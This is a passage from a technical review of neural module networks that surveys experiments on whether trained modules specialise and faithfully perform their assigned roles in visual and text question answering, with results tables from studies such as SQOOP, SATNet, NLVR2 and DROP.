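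| Partners per symbol | Starting $p(\text{tree})$ | Residual: final $p(\text{tree})$ | Residual: error | Find: final $p(\text{tree})$ | Find: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.89% | 0.00 | 47.54% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.64% | 0.94 | 0.78% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.16% | 1.00 | 0.41% |
| 18 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 3.99% | 0.02 | 5.11% |
| 18 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.19% | 1.00 | 0.17% |
| 18 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.12% | 1.00 | 0.11% |

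The tree's starting probability mattered most. From 0.9 the network always kept the tree, and from 0.1 it usually didn't find it. A chain can fit the training questions too, so training on the answers does little to make the network switch. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that 0.1 is a generous start, because the number of possible layouts grows exponentially in a realistic task.

In one row, the network generalised well without settling on a layout. With Residual modules and one partner per symbol, $p(\text{tree})$ started at 0.5 and ended at 0.56, yet the error rate was only 1.64 percent. When tested separately, the tree was right about 99 percent of the time and the chain about 60 percent. If the tree gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the chain gives it 0, the mixture still gives it 0.56 × 0.99 ≈ 0.55, which is enough to make it the predicted answer. The loss, which takes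 confidence into account, was higher than for a settled tree (0.27 compared with 0.03). Someone who looked only at accuracy would therefore miss that almost half of the weight was on a layout that doesn't work.

A little supervision of the programs helps a lot. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, treated the programs as a language that each program generator teaches to the next. A generator and a set of modules train together on answers and a few gold programs. The generator then writes programs for the training questions, and a new generator trains on them for only a limited number of steps. Regular patterns are easier to learn than idiosyncratic ones, so they are more likely to be passed on.

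On a small dataset of coloured shapes, this raised accuracy on unseen types of question from 60.5 to 85.8 percent with 20 gold programs, and from 69.2 to 97.1 percent with 135. All the systems fitted the training questions perfectly, with or without the method. On CLEVR, the method reached 96.4 percent accuracy with 100 gold programs, while Johnson's system used 18,000 for a similar result. The gains on new combinations of CLEVR's concepts were uneven, and accuracy on one type of question fell slightly. Vani and colleagues describe learning such programs without supervision as "thus far infeasible" in visual question answering. They checked the programs against gold ones but did not check the modules' outputs.

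### Letting the system assign the words

In a second experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree and let training decide which word each module receives, by learning the weights in an average of the three word vectors. On the hardest version the error rate was 27.19 percent and varied widely between runs. It fell to 2.82 percent with two partners per symbol and 0.16 percent with 18. One failed run out of ten accounts for almost all of the 2.82 percent.

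In the successful runs, the relation module usually received only the relation word, and the two symbol modules focused on different symbols. But both symbol modules also put a lot of weight on the relation word. So a module that should find the A also received "left of", much like the `find` module in Hu's 2017 system that attended to "right".

To measure how well the symbols were divided up, the team defined an attention quality:

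$$\kappa = \min_{w \in \{X, Y\}} \; \max_{k \in \{1, 2\}} \; \frac{\alpha_{k,w}}{1 - \alpha_{k,R}}$$

Here $\alpha_{k,w}$ is the weight that module $k$ gives to word $w$, $X$ and $Y$ are the two symbols, and $R$ is the relation. For each symbol, the formula takes the value from the module that focuses on it most, and $\kappa$ is the lower of the two values. Suppose module 1 gives the words $X$, $Y$ and $R$ the weights 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and module 2 gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The highest value for $X$ is 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and the highest for $Y$ is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so $\kappa$ is 0.75. It is 1 when the modules divide the symbols perfectly and 0 when both give all their weight to $X$.

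On the hardest version, the runs that generalised were mostly those with a high $\kappa$. With two partners per symbol, many runs generalised well at a $\kappa$ of about 0.6, where at least one symbol has no module mostly to itself. So with slightly more varied training questions, good answers to new questions no longer show that the roles are separate. The formula also divides out the weight on the relation word, so even a $\kappa$ of 1 is compatible with blurred roles.

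MAC showed the same pattern. In 3 of 15 runs, its error rate on the hardest version was only about 0.5 percent, and in those runs one cell focused on each symbol. But models whose cells were forced to attend this way from the start did not perform as well as the successful runs, so clean attention alone does not explain the success.

### How finely should the work be divided?

D'Amario and colleagues tested whether smaller, more specialised modules would prevent blurred roles. They used gold programs, so that errors in the layout could not interfere. They divided the network into an image encoder, intermediate modules and a final classifier. At each stage they used either one module for everything, one for each group of related jobs (such as all the colours), or one for each job.

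The main test used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, and training included only some of the 450 possible combinations. All the systems scored close to 100 percent on familiar combinations but much lower on new ones. Using one module for each group of jobs worked best, in some cases by about 15 percentage points. One module for everything did worst, and one module per job came in between. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations made no difference, so a lack of data doesn't explain why one module per job fell short.

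Dividing the image encoder mattered most, although most module networks share one encoder among all the modules. A shared encoder can mix colour with shape in its features before the colour and shape modules receive them. This fits the result from linear networks that division helps only when the inputs are divided too.

D'Amario and colleagues then applied the idea to the CLEVR test in which cubes and cylinders exchange colour palettes. Using a separate encoder for each group of jobs raised accuracy on the exchanged colours from 73.2 to 77.3 percent, but lowered it on familiar ones from 98.0 to 94.4 percent. Accuracy rose from 40 to 52 percent on questions asking for an object's shape, but fell from 89 to 79 percent on questions asking whether two objects had the same shape.

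Spheres keep their colours in this test. If a third of the shape questions are about spheres and the system gets those right, a score of 40 percent means it gets roughly nine in ten of the cubes and cylinders wrong, which is far worse than guessing. The shape module probably responds mostly to colour, even though the system had the correct program and answered familiar questions almost perfectly. Separate encoders reduced the problem, but by the same estimate the system still got only about 28 percent of the cubes and cylinders right.

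### Which module handles which rule?

In these experiments, researchers chose the jobs to be divided among the modules. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) studied whether modules divide up the work by themselves. Each example has a label identifying which of $R$ rules produced the answer. In the simplest case, each rule multiplies two inputs by its own pair of coefficients and adds the results. The network has one module per rule, and its output is $\hat{y} = \sum_m p_m \hat{y}_m$, where $\hat{y}_m$ is the answer from module $m$ and $p_m$ is the weight given to that answer.

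They compared four systems:

- A monolithic system is a single network that receives the inputs and the rule label.
- In a modular system, each module uses both to produce an answer and a score that determines its weight.
- An operation-only system sets the weights from the rule label alone, so the inputs can't distract it.
- With ground-truth routing, the researchers assign each rule to its own module.

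Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Ground-truth routing usually gave the best results, especially with many rules. The modular system beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly, and the monolithic system was sometimes better when there were few rules.

Two kinds of measure show what went wrong. Collapse means that some modules go unused. The measure for the worst case is $C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$, where $p(m)$ is the share of the work that module $m$ does, and another measure averages the underuse over all modules. Specialisation means that each rule has its own module. One way to measure it is to make a table of how often each module handles each rule and calculate its distance from the nearest table with exactly one module per rule. Another is to change how common the rules are and see whether the use of the modules changes to match. A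 third uses the information that the choice of module gives about the rule:

$$S_{IMI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(m, r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}\right]$$

Low values are better on all of these measures. With four equally common rules and four modules, three simple cases come out as follows:

| Routing | $C_W$ | $S_{IMI}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
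| Two rules share a module and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

Both the modular and the operation-only systems showed substantial collapse and specialised poorly, and both problems grew with the number of rules. The operation-only system did slightly better, but its result is more surprising. Its routing depended only on the rule label, which was all it needed to divide the work perfectly, yet training on the answers didn't produce that division.

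These measures describe routing, not what each module computes. That matters little in this task because each module produces a complete answer, so a module that handles a rule alone and answers correctly must have learned the rule. In a module network such as `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, however, only `count` produces an answer. Perfect specialisation, as Mittal and colleagues define it, would there mean running the gold program. A network can do that and still contain unfaithful modules, such as the `find` modules in the dog example and the shape module in CLEVR.

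The same caution applies to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), in which groups of neurons compete for inputs. The groups' activity comes to correlate with particular classes of input, with little loss of accuracy. This correlation shows which inputs a group responds to, but the group could still do something unexpected with them.

### How much separation is enough?

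Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, examined the internals of modules. They built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each, and gave each half its own handwritten digit. The network must return one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the digits have the same parity. Each half therefore needs only one bit from the other. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the halves from one to all 10,000 in each direction.

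They then measured what information each half held about each digit. In one test, they froze the trained network, retrained only a small readout behind a bottleneck of five neurons, and checked how well it could recognise either digit. In another, they searched for the 5 percent of weights most useful for recognising a given digit and counted how many were in each half. They also compared a half's activity across pairs of inputs that shared one digit.

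By all three measures, the halves became specialised only when the connections between them were very sparse. For two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than about 1 percent of the possible connections were present. A network's wiring can therefore look clearly divided while both halves process both digits. Béna and Goodman conclude that modules may need extremely narrow channels between them, or some other pressure to specialise.

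Noise is one such pressure. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained an undivided network to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. Such a network usually mixes the inputs in its early layers and separates them again later. The mixing remained when every neuron received the same amount of random noise during training, but the network separated into four independent channels when more active neurons received more noise. A mixed network relies on unwanted terms cancelling each other, and noise disrupts the cancellation.

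They found that a penalty on the network's weights $W$ and activations $h$ has the same effect without any noise:

$$L_{WA} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i,j} [W_\ell]_{ij}^2\,[h_\ell]_j^2$$

The penalty is large when a highly active neuron has strong outgoing connections. The penalty worked well with a common type of neuron whose output keeps rising with its input, but much less well with types whose output levels off. The number of examples required also grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. To learn that one output doesn't depend on the other inputs, the network needs examples that are close together in every dimension.

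Qian and colleagues also tested networks that they had divided in advance, and here they compared the modules' outputs with the correct functions. The task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \exp\left(-\frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each of the two modules received one input, and later layers added their outputs and transformed the sum. The right role for each module is to square its input, apart from a scale factor and a constant. Training used only inputs with the same sign, and testing used inputs with different signs. In most runs the modules learned to square their inputs, and the network handled the new cases well.

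In about 2 or 3 of every 20 runs, however, the modules learned something else that fitted the training data equally well. In the simplest case, each module squares its input but keeps the sign, so that $-2$ becomes $-4$, and the later layers ignore the sign of the sum. For the inputs $-1$ and $-2$, the sum is $-1 - 4 = -5$, and dropping the sign gives the correct 5. For $1$ and $-2$, the sum is $1 - 4 = -3$, so the network uses 3 where it should use 5. This is a small example of two trained parts that are both wrong but compensate for each other, and dividing the network into modules did not prevent it. The main comparison leaves out these runs because the team discarded the five highest and five lowest losses before averaging.

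In another experiment, the layers after the modules did some of the modules' computation when each module had only one layer. Modules with two or more layers mostly computed their functions themselves, even when the network after them was deeper. Whether a module keeps to its role therefore depends partly on whether it has enough capacity to perform it.

### The Sudoku solver that had the labels

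Intermediate supervision can easily go unnoticed, as it did in a well-known success of SATNet, a 2019 network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Its developers combined it with a digit reader and trained the two together on Sudoku puzzles made of handwritten digits. The system solved 63.2 percent of new puzzles, apparently without labels for the digit in each picture.

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that the training had supplied this information. SATNet outputs all 81 cells of the grid, including those the puzzle gives (about 36 on average), and the loss compared all 81 with the solution. Since SATNet copies the given cells unchanged, the loss on those cells compared the digit reader's output directly with the correct digit, which in effect trained the reader on labeled digits.

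Without the given cells in the loss, the system solved no puzzles, and the digit reader did no better than chance. SATNet's performance on puzzles with typed digits stayed at 97.6 percent. So SATNet could learn the rules of Sudoku, but training on the solutions did not teach the digit reader to read. Even with the leaked labels, 8 of 10 runs failed. In the two that worked, the digit reader learned to recognise digits before the system started solving puzzles.

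The answers were wrong too, so this isn't a reasoning shortcut. A correct solution existed, but training couldn't find it when both parts started from scratch. The case matters for faithfulness because the digit reader in the original system did do its job, and readers could easily have credited the architecture or the end-task supervision for that.

Chang and colleagues proposed a simpler test for such systems, in which a network reads one digit and a logic layer maps it to one of ten output symbols. SATNet often failed this test too, until Chang and colleagues made the digit reader learn more slowly than the logic layer. Further changes raised its accuracy to 99.1 percent. But a system can pass the test even if its digit reader names the digits incorrectly, because a trained logic layer, like the trained adder, can make up for any one-to-one relabelling.

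Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, confirmed that without the leaked labels the system solved no puzzles and its digit accuracy was 11.6 percent. They traced individual failed runs to a software bug and to how the system passed the labels to the digit reader. After they fixed both, the version with labels reliably solved 66.5 percent of puzzles.

They also trained the system without the labels. An algorithm first sorts the pictures into nine groups by appearance, and the digit reader learns to recognise the groups. The system then works out which group stands for which digit while it learns the rules, using only the solutions for the empty cells. The trained system solved 64.8 percent of puzzles, and its digit reader was 98.9 percent accurate. However, the digit reader has to start close to its final role. The rest of the training succeeds only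 if the initial sorting is at least about 88 percent accurate, and 4 of 10 sorting runs fell short of that.

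## Module outputs checked against human annotation

When a computer generates a picture, researchers know where every object is and can score a module's output automatically. For photographs and ordinary prose, people have to mark what each step should return. Subramanian and colleagues collected such annotations for 751 examples, which provide some of the most direct evidence on whether trained modules do the jobs they are named for. Two earlier studies had checked modules on CLEVR, one by measuring where the modules' attention fell and the other by asking people to predict when a network would fail.

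### Where the attention falls

The modules in *Transparency by Design* pass attention masks to each other. To test whether the masks covered the right objects, the team generated 1,000 pictures and 10,000 questions and examined the modules that select objects by a property, such as "large" or "metal". They computed the centre of mass of each region a module attended to and checked whether that point lay on an object the module should have selected. Precision is the share of attended regions that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct objects that the module found.

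| Version of the network | Accuracy on CLEVR | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| With a penalty on attention | 98.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With the penalty and finer image features | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The original network answered almost every question correctly even though more than half of the regions it attended to were wrong. Most of the stray attention was on empty background, and precision was 0.95 when the team counted only objects. The team's explanation is that later modules can ignore the background because it contains no objects, so the stray attention doesn't affect the answer and the module that produced it gets no error signal. A small penalty on all attention provided that signal. Precision more than doubled while accuracy fell by 0.2 points, so accuracy did not indicate the quality of the attention masks.

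Stray attention on the background is harmless, but the network also had a serious fault that these scores don't reflect, because the test pictures resembled the training pictures. When cubes and cylinders exchanged colour palettes, the probability that a version with the penalty identified an object's shape correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.22, while for colour it fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. In one picture, the module that should find cubes missed a cyan cube and put some attention on a brown cylinder. Cubes in the training pictures were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, so the module had learned something closer to "cube in one of the usual colours", which produces the same masks as "cube" on those pictures.

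The team scored the masks directly because reconstructed attention can change even when the module's behaviour doesn't. Johnson's modules pass blocks of features, so researchers have to reconstruct their attention by tracing the answer backwards through the network. When the team changed the last step of such a network from identifying a colour to identifying a size, the reconstructed attention of an earlier module changed, although the later step can't have affected what that module did.

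### Can people tell when the network fails?

Hu and colleagues tested whether the steps of their 2018 network were useful to people. For each network in the study, they collected 100 questions it answered correctly and 100 it got wrong. They showed crowd workers the words and image regions the network attended to at each step, hid the final answer, and asked whether the network had succeeded. Guessing would be right half the time. They also had workers rate how clear the steps were, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear).

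| Network | Clarity | Correct predictions (95% interval) | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu's, trained with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% (47.6–61.4) | 96.5% |
| Hu's, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% (55.8–69.2) | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% (49.6–63.4) | 98.9% |

The workers found the first network clearest, but they predicted its failures no better than chance. They clearly beat chance only for the network trained without expert layouts, and they were still wrong on three in eight of its examples.

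Hu and colleagues suspect that the expert layouts caused the difference, but the gap of 8 points between the two versions is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance. Another possible reason is that the more accurate network makes fewer mistakes, and those are harder to spot. The result still shows that people can find a network's steps clear without being able to tell when those steps are wrong.

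The display also omitted every module except the one with the most weight at each step, whereas the network averages over all of them. When the team ran only the top module at each step, accuracy fell from 93.0 to 90.0 percent for the version without expert layouts and from 96.5 to 94.8 percent for the version with them. Some answers therefore depended on modules the workers did not see.

### Drawing the right boxes by hand

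Subramanian and colleagues used NLVR2, a dataset in which a system must judge whether a sentence about a pair of photographs is true or false. The sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes the program `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. They generated gold programs for 26,311 training examples and 5,772 development examples from crowd workers' breakdowns of the sentences. The network used gold programs in both training and testing, and these programs specified which words each module should attend to.

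For 536 development examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should return. They did this for `find`, `filter`, `relocate` and `with-relation`, which keeps the objects that stand in a given relation to others. The network chooses among 36 boxes that the object detector proposes for each picture, and these rarely coincide with the ones drawn by hand. The team therefore counted two boxes as a match if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. They counted a box as selected if the module gave it a probability above 0.5. The scores are then

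$$P = \frac{\text{selected boxes that match a drawn box}}{\text{selected boxes}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{drawn boxes that match a selected box}}{\text{drawn boxes}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The team calculated precision, recall and $F_1$ for each example and then averaged them, so the average $F_1$ can be far below both average precision and average recall. Suppose a module selects one of the ten correct boxes and no others in the first example, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. In the second example it selects all 36 boxes, only two of which are correct, for a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 1. Average precision is 0.53 and average recall is 0.55, but the $F_1$ scores are 0.18 and 0.11, which average 0.14. Something similar must have happened with the least faithful network in the study, which had an average precision and recall of 0.39 each but an average $F_1$ of 0.11.

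A perfect module would score 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

### Three ways to count

Every NLVR2 program contains a `count` module, since even "there is a dog" becomes a check that the number of dogs is at least one. An error in the answer has to pass back through `count` before it can correct `find` or `filter`. Subramanian and colleagues compared three designs:

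- Layer-count multiplies each box's visual features by the probability it receives for that box, adds up the results and turns the total into a number with trained layers.
- Sum-count adds up the probabilities and has nothing to learn.
- Graph-count receives the probabilities and the positions of the boxes, but no visual features. With fewer than 300 trained parameters, it learns to merge boxes that overlap and to discount unlikely ones.

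They then changed the network with Graph-count in two more ways, altering the words each module receives and giving `find` and `filter` some extra training.

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness ($F_1$) | `find` | `filter` | `with-relation` | `relocate` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
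| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Graph-count, separate words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Graph-count, pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Ceiling | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

LXMERT, a network of the same kind but not divided into modules, reached 71.7 percent accuracy. Layer-count was the most accurate of the module networks but had the least faithful modules.

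The example in which Layer-count counted three people from meaningless probabilities shows how it does other modules' work. The `find` module gave most of the boxes a probability of about 0.34. If every box gets the same probability, the weighted sum of the features is a scaled-down summary of the whole image, and the trained layers can learn to predict the number of people from it. LXMERT also processes the boxes together with the sentence, so a box's features may already reflect whether it is relevant to the sentence. Because the final answer is correct, training doesn't correct `find`.

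Sum-count can't do this. If all 36 boxes have a probability of 0.34, it returns about 12, and training lowers the probabilities until the total is closer to 3. But each box contributes to the total in the same way, so nothing indicates which boxes are wrong. NLVR2 labels don't include the number, only whether the whole sentence is true. This may be why removing the visual features from `count` raised the score only to 0.28.

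Adding the box probabilities counts a dog twice when two boxes overlap on it, and counts twenty boxes with a 5 percent probability each as one dog. Graph-count corrects both errors and recovers 1.2 points of accuracy without changing the overall faithfulness score.

### Separate words and borrowed labels

Context-dependent word vectors probably explain some of the remaining errors. For "the llamas in both images are eating", `find[llamas]` selected no llamas. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that it was in effect searching for llamas that were eating, and there were none. When they blanked out the words that the module was not supposed to attend to, it selected the llamas correctly. On average, this change made the modules more faithful but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

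The team pretrained the modules on GQA, another collection of photographs, in which people had already labelled the objects. Questions such as "Are there any red cars?" need only `find` and `filter`, and the labels determine which boxes each module should return. The team scored both the modules' outputs and the final answers during pretraining, but stopped checking the outputs once training on NLVR2 began. Even so, the faithfulness score rose from 0.28 to 0.36 and accuracy stayed the same.

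The changes work better together. Separate words add 0.05 to the score and pretraining adds 0.08, but the two together add 0.19. Perhaps pretraining teaches `find[cars]` to return all the cars, and `find` is more likely to keep doing so if it never receives the word "red". The `with-relation` module also improved, from 0.37 to 0.47, although it had no labels of its own. It may simply have received better inputs.

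The most faithful network is 2.5 points less accurate than Layer-count. Its faithfulness score of 0.47 is still only a little more than half the highest achievable score.

### How much depends on the scoring?

Some of that shortfall comes from how boxes are matched, not from modules departing from their roles. A selected box that overlaps a human-drawn one by 45 percent counts as wrong, although the module may well have found the right object. The team therefore also calculated precision by penalising only selected boxes that overlap no drawn box. They also tried two other ways of averaging.

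| Scoring method | Layer-count | Sum-count | Graph-count, both changes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| The same, near misses not penalised | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over single module runs | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The same networks come first and last each time, but the gap between their scores ranges from 0.16 to 0.37. In the pooled scores, only about 7 percent of the boxes that the Layer-count network selected were correct. The order in the middle of the ranking means little, because plain Sum-count comes second of the six networks when each module run counts separately, ahead of Graph-count with either change alone.

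Rare objects also lower the scores. The average for `find[dogs]` was 0.71, but it was 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Water and grass score badly because it is hard to decide where to draw a box around them. Small objects are also a problem, which may explain the low scores for `relocate`. It often has to find things like tongues and spots, and its drawn boxes cover only 7 percent of the picture on average, compared with 19 percent for `find` and `filter`. The Layer-count network has the highest `relocate` score in the main results, but the network with both changes has the highest in the pooled results.

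The comparison between Layer-count and the best network still holds, because all the networks used the same pictures and the same drawn boxes. The absolute scores are much harder to interpret, since a score of 0.47 reflects both modules departing from their assigned roles and errors in recognizing what is in the pictures.

The gold programs have faults too. For "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", the program finds the brown dog, then finds it again to locate its tongue, and joins the two results using `with-relation`. The second result alone would have been enough, so `with-relation` is redundant. Labels for single steps can also be incomplete. *Detection-based Intermediate Supervision for Visual Question Answering* (2023) criticises an earlier method for accepting only the objects on one annotated path to the answer and ignoring others that might be just as correct.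 *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) acknowledges that labels cannot be obtained for some modules.

### Text modules and the answer extractor

Subramanian and colleagues also tested a module network on DROP, a collection of questions about written passages that often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Here `find[touchdown]` should locate the touchdowns in a report of a football game. It outputs a probability for each word of the passage, and the probabilities add up to 1. For 215 questions, the team marked the stretches of text, $s_1$ to $s_N$, that each module should select. The score for a module's output is

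$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of word $j$. Lower is better, because the score falls as more probability lands on the marked text.

The best possible score depends on the number of marked stretches. It is 0 for one stretch. For three, it is 3 log 3, or about 3.3, because a module must divide its probability among them, and a perfect module would give each a third. With three marked stretches, a score of 13.7 means the module typically gives each about 1 percent, and a score of 7.6 means it gives each about 8 percent.

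| Training and modules | Answer $F_1$ | Faithfulness (lower is better) | `find` | `filter` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gold programs, with answer extractor | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| No gold programs, without answer extractor | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Some gold programs, no module supervision | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 16.9 |
| Some gold programs, module supervision | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
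| Some gold programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 11.1 |

The clearest bypass is `extract-answer`, a module that picks the answer directly from the passage and that the parser may use as the entire program. It helps with questions the other modules can't handle, and performance fell by 2.7 points when it was removed. But it also made the other modules less faithful. Whenever the parser chose it, they received no training on that question, and the language encoder that all the modules share learned to do the reasoning internally. This reduced faithfulness even in programs that didn't use the extractor. On gold programs, which contain only ordinary steps, `find` scored 13.3 when the extractor had been available in training and 8.1 when it had not (lower is more faithful).

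Direct supervision improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5, here without reducing accuracy. It covered only two modules, `find-num` and `find-date`, which look up the numbers and dates that belong to an event. The labels were easy to obtain because simple rules extracted them from the text. The scores for `find` and `filter` also improved greatly, although neither had labels. A likely reason is that `find-num` works from the output of an earlier module, so it can hardly return the lengths of touchdowns that `find` hasn't located.

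Gold programs alone are a much weaker signal. As *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021) points out, they supervise only the layout and leave the modules' outputs free. It is unclear whether gold programs do harm. The network with programs scored worse (11.2) than the one without programs or extractor (6.9), but the paper doesn't say whether the networks without programs had module supervision. If they did, the two scores are not comparable.

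### Taking the sorting modules away

If a program lacks a step, another module has to do that step's work. The program for finding the longest touchdown is `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`. Without `find-max-num`, only `find[touchdown]` is left, and it has to return the longest touchdown instead of all touchdowns. To test this effect, the team trained a network without the sorting and comparison modules.

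The paper reports that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4" but doesn't say from what. The comparison must be with 6.5, the score of the network with module supervision, because lower scores are better and 8.4 would be an improvement on the 11.2 of the network without it. *Learning to Compositionally Reason over Natural Language* (Gupta, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's authors, repeats the sentence and the numbers without clarifying them.

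The comparison with 6.5 is fair only if the network without sorting modules also had module supervision, which the paper never confirms. If it didn't, the right comparison is with 11.2, which would mean that removing the sorting modules made the others more faithful. The paper's wording suggests that it did have supervision, and so does one of its examples, in which a `find` module trained without sorting modules missed a two-yard touchdown run. A module that has learned to favour long runs would be expected to make this kind of error. Still, this comparison is weaker evidence than the results on the answer extractor and on module supervision.

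### Does faithfulness help with new programs?

The more faithful networks did no better on new programs in NLVR2, even though on SQOOP the layout that generalised to new pairs of symbols was the one that gave each module a clear job. Subramanian and colleagues tested three of their NLVR2 networks: Layer-count, Sum-count, and Graph-count with both changes. They trained on short programs and tested on long ones, trained on programs with at most one `filter` and tested on programs with two or more, and trained on programs that never combined `filter` with `with-relation` and tested on programs that did. The least faithful network tended to do best.

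The result on DROP was very different. The training questions asked for the largest number or whether one number was greater than another, and the test questions asked for the smallest or whether one was less. The network had gold programs throughout. Trained only on answers, it scored 32.3 $F_1$ on the test questions, and with module supervision it scored 78.3. Gupta concludes that modules generalise better to new programs once they have learned their intended jobs.

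End-task supervision could explain this result. If every training question asks for the longest touchdown, `find-num` can put all its weight on the longest and the answer will still be right every time. It then passes on nothing useful when a question asks for the shortest. However, this split is the most favourable case for module supervision, because it depends on the modules that had labels. The supervised network also had extra information about numbers, so some of the gain may not come from modules keeping more closely to their roles.

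On NLVR2, even the most faithful network often produced wrong intermediate outputs. A `count` module that can only sum its inputs passes those errors on, and longer programs create more chances for error. Layer-count can bypass a bad output by using the image directly. Faithful modules probably help with new programs only if they are also accurate, and until they are, a bypass may make a system more robust.

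### Right outputs that nobody uses

For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the picture shows two dogs, only one of which is black. The network correctly answered False, but its `find[dogs]` missed a dog, which Subramanian and colleagues attribute to `find` doing the job of `filter`. If `find` returned only the black dog, and `filter` and `count` had then worked correctly, both counts would have been 1 and the answer would have been True, so a second fault must have offset the first. `filter` can't have restored the other dog, because in this design it can only lower the probabilities it receives. Either `filter` wrongly removed the black dog, or `count` used the visual features instead of the probabilities passed to it.

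Layer-count can also ignore correct outputs, and a high faithfulness score would not reveal this. With Sum-count, raising one box's probability from 0 to 1 adds exactly one to the count, whatever the picture shows, so the module cannot ignore correct outputs.

Some recent systems use the same idea. *Answer with Evidence* (2026), which deals with questions about roadside traffic scenes, notes that earlier models could state a number that disagreed with the boxes they drew. Its own system derives the answer from the boxes it lists.

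The survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) reports that research on module networks became less popular, and annotation has moved to other kinds of model. *VISTAQA* (2026) contains 1,157 expert-curated examples and requires a model to mark the pixels that support its answer. Even the strongest systems did poorly when both the answer and the evidence had to be right. For *GRACE* (2026), people labelled each step of a language model's written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. Such annotations can expose a wrong step or wrong evidence, but they can't show that the model relied on the correct steps or evidence.

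Tests that change the intermediate output can show this. *Attention in Reasoning* (2022) replaced a model's attention with random attention and with correct attention. Accurate attention generally went with better answers, but not always, partly because a model can attend to the right object and still get its colour wrong. Somov and colleagues likewise replaced incorrect rubrics with correct ones in part of their study of language models. Researchers could run the same test on a module network by replacing the output of `filter` with the boxes that experts drew for NLVR2, then check whether the output of `count` changes to match.

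## Experiments with training signals that keep modules to their roles

Labels for the correct output of every step would help keep modules to their roles, but few training sets have them. In the 2020 study of DROP, labels for only two modules also improved other modules, which suggests that partial labels can help a lot. Researchers have since tried signals that need fewer labels, or labels that a computer can work out from existing annotations. Several of these studies checked only whether the answers improved.

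### Questions that share a step

Two questions about a passage often need the same step. For example, "How many field goals were scored?" and "What was the shortest field goal?" both begin with `find[field goals]`, which should return the same words of the passage each time. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* trains the module to make these outputs match, which doesn't require knowing the correct output.

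In an ordinary module network they often don't match, because the word vectors that `find` receives depend on the rest of the question. For questions about the longest or shortest field goal, the team found that `find` went straight to that one, leaving the sorting module nothing to do. They therefore added a loss for disagreement. If $p$ and $q$ are the two outputs, each a probability distribution over the words of the passage, the loss is

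$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} + \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

It is 0 when the outputs are identical. If one output assigns two field goals probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other assigns them 0.5 each, it is about 0.88.

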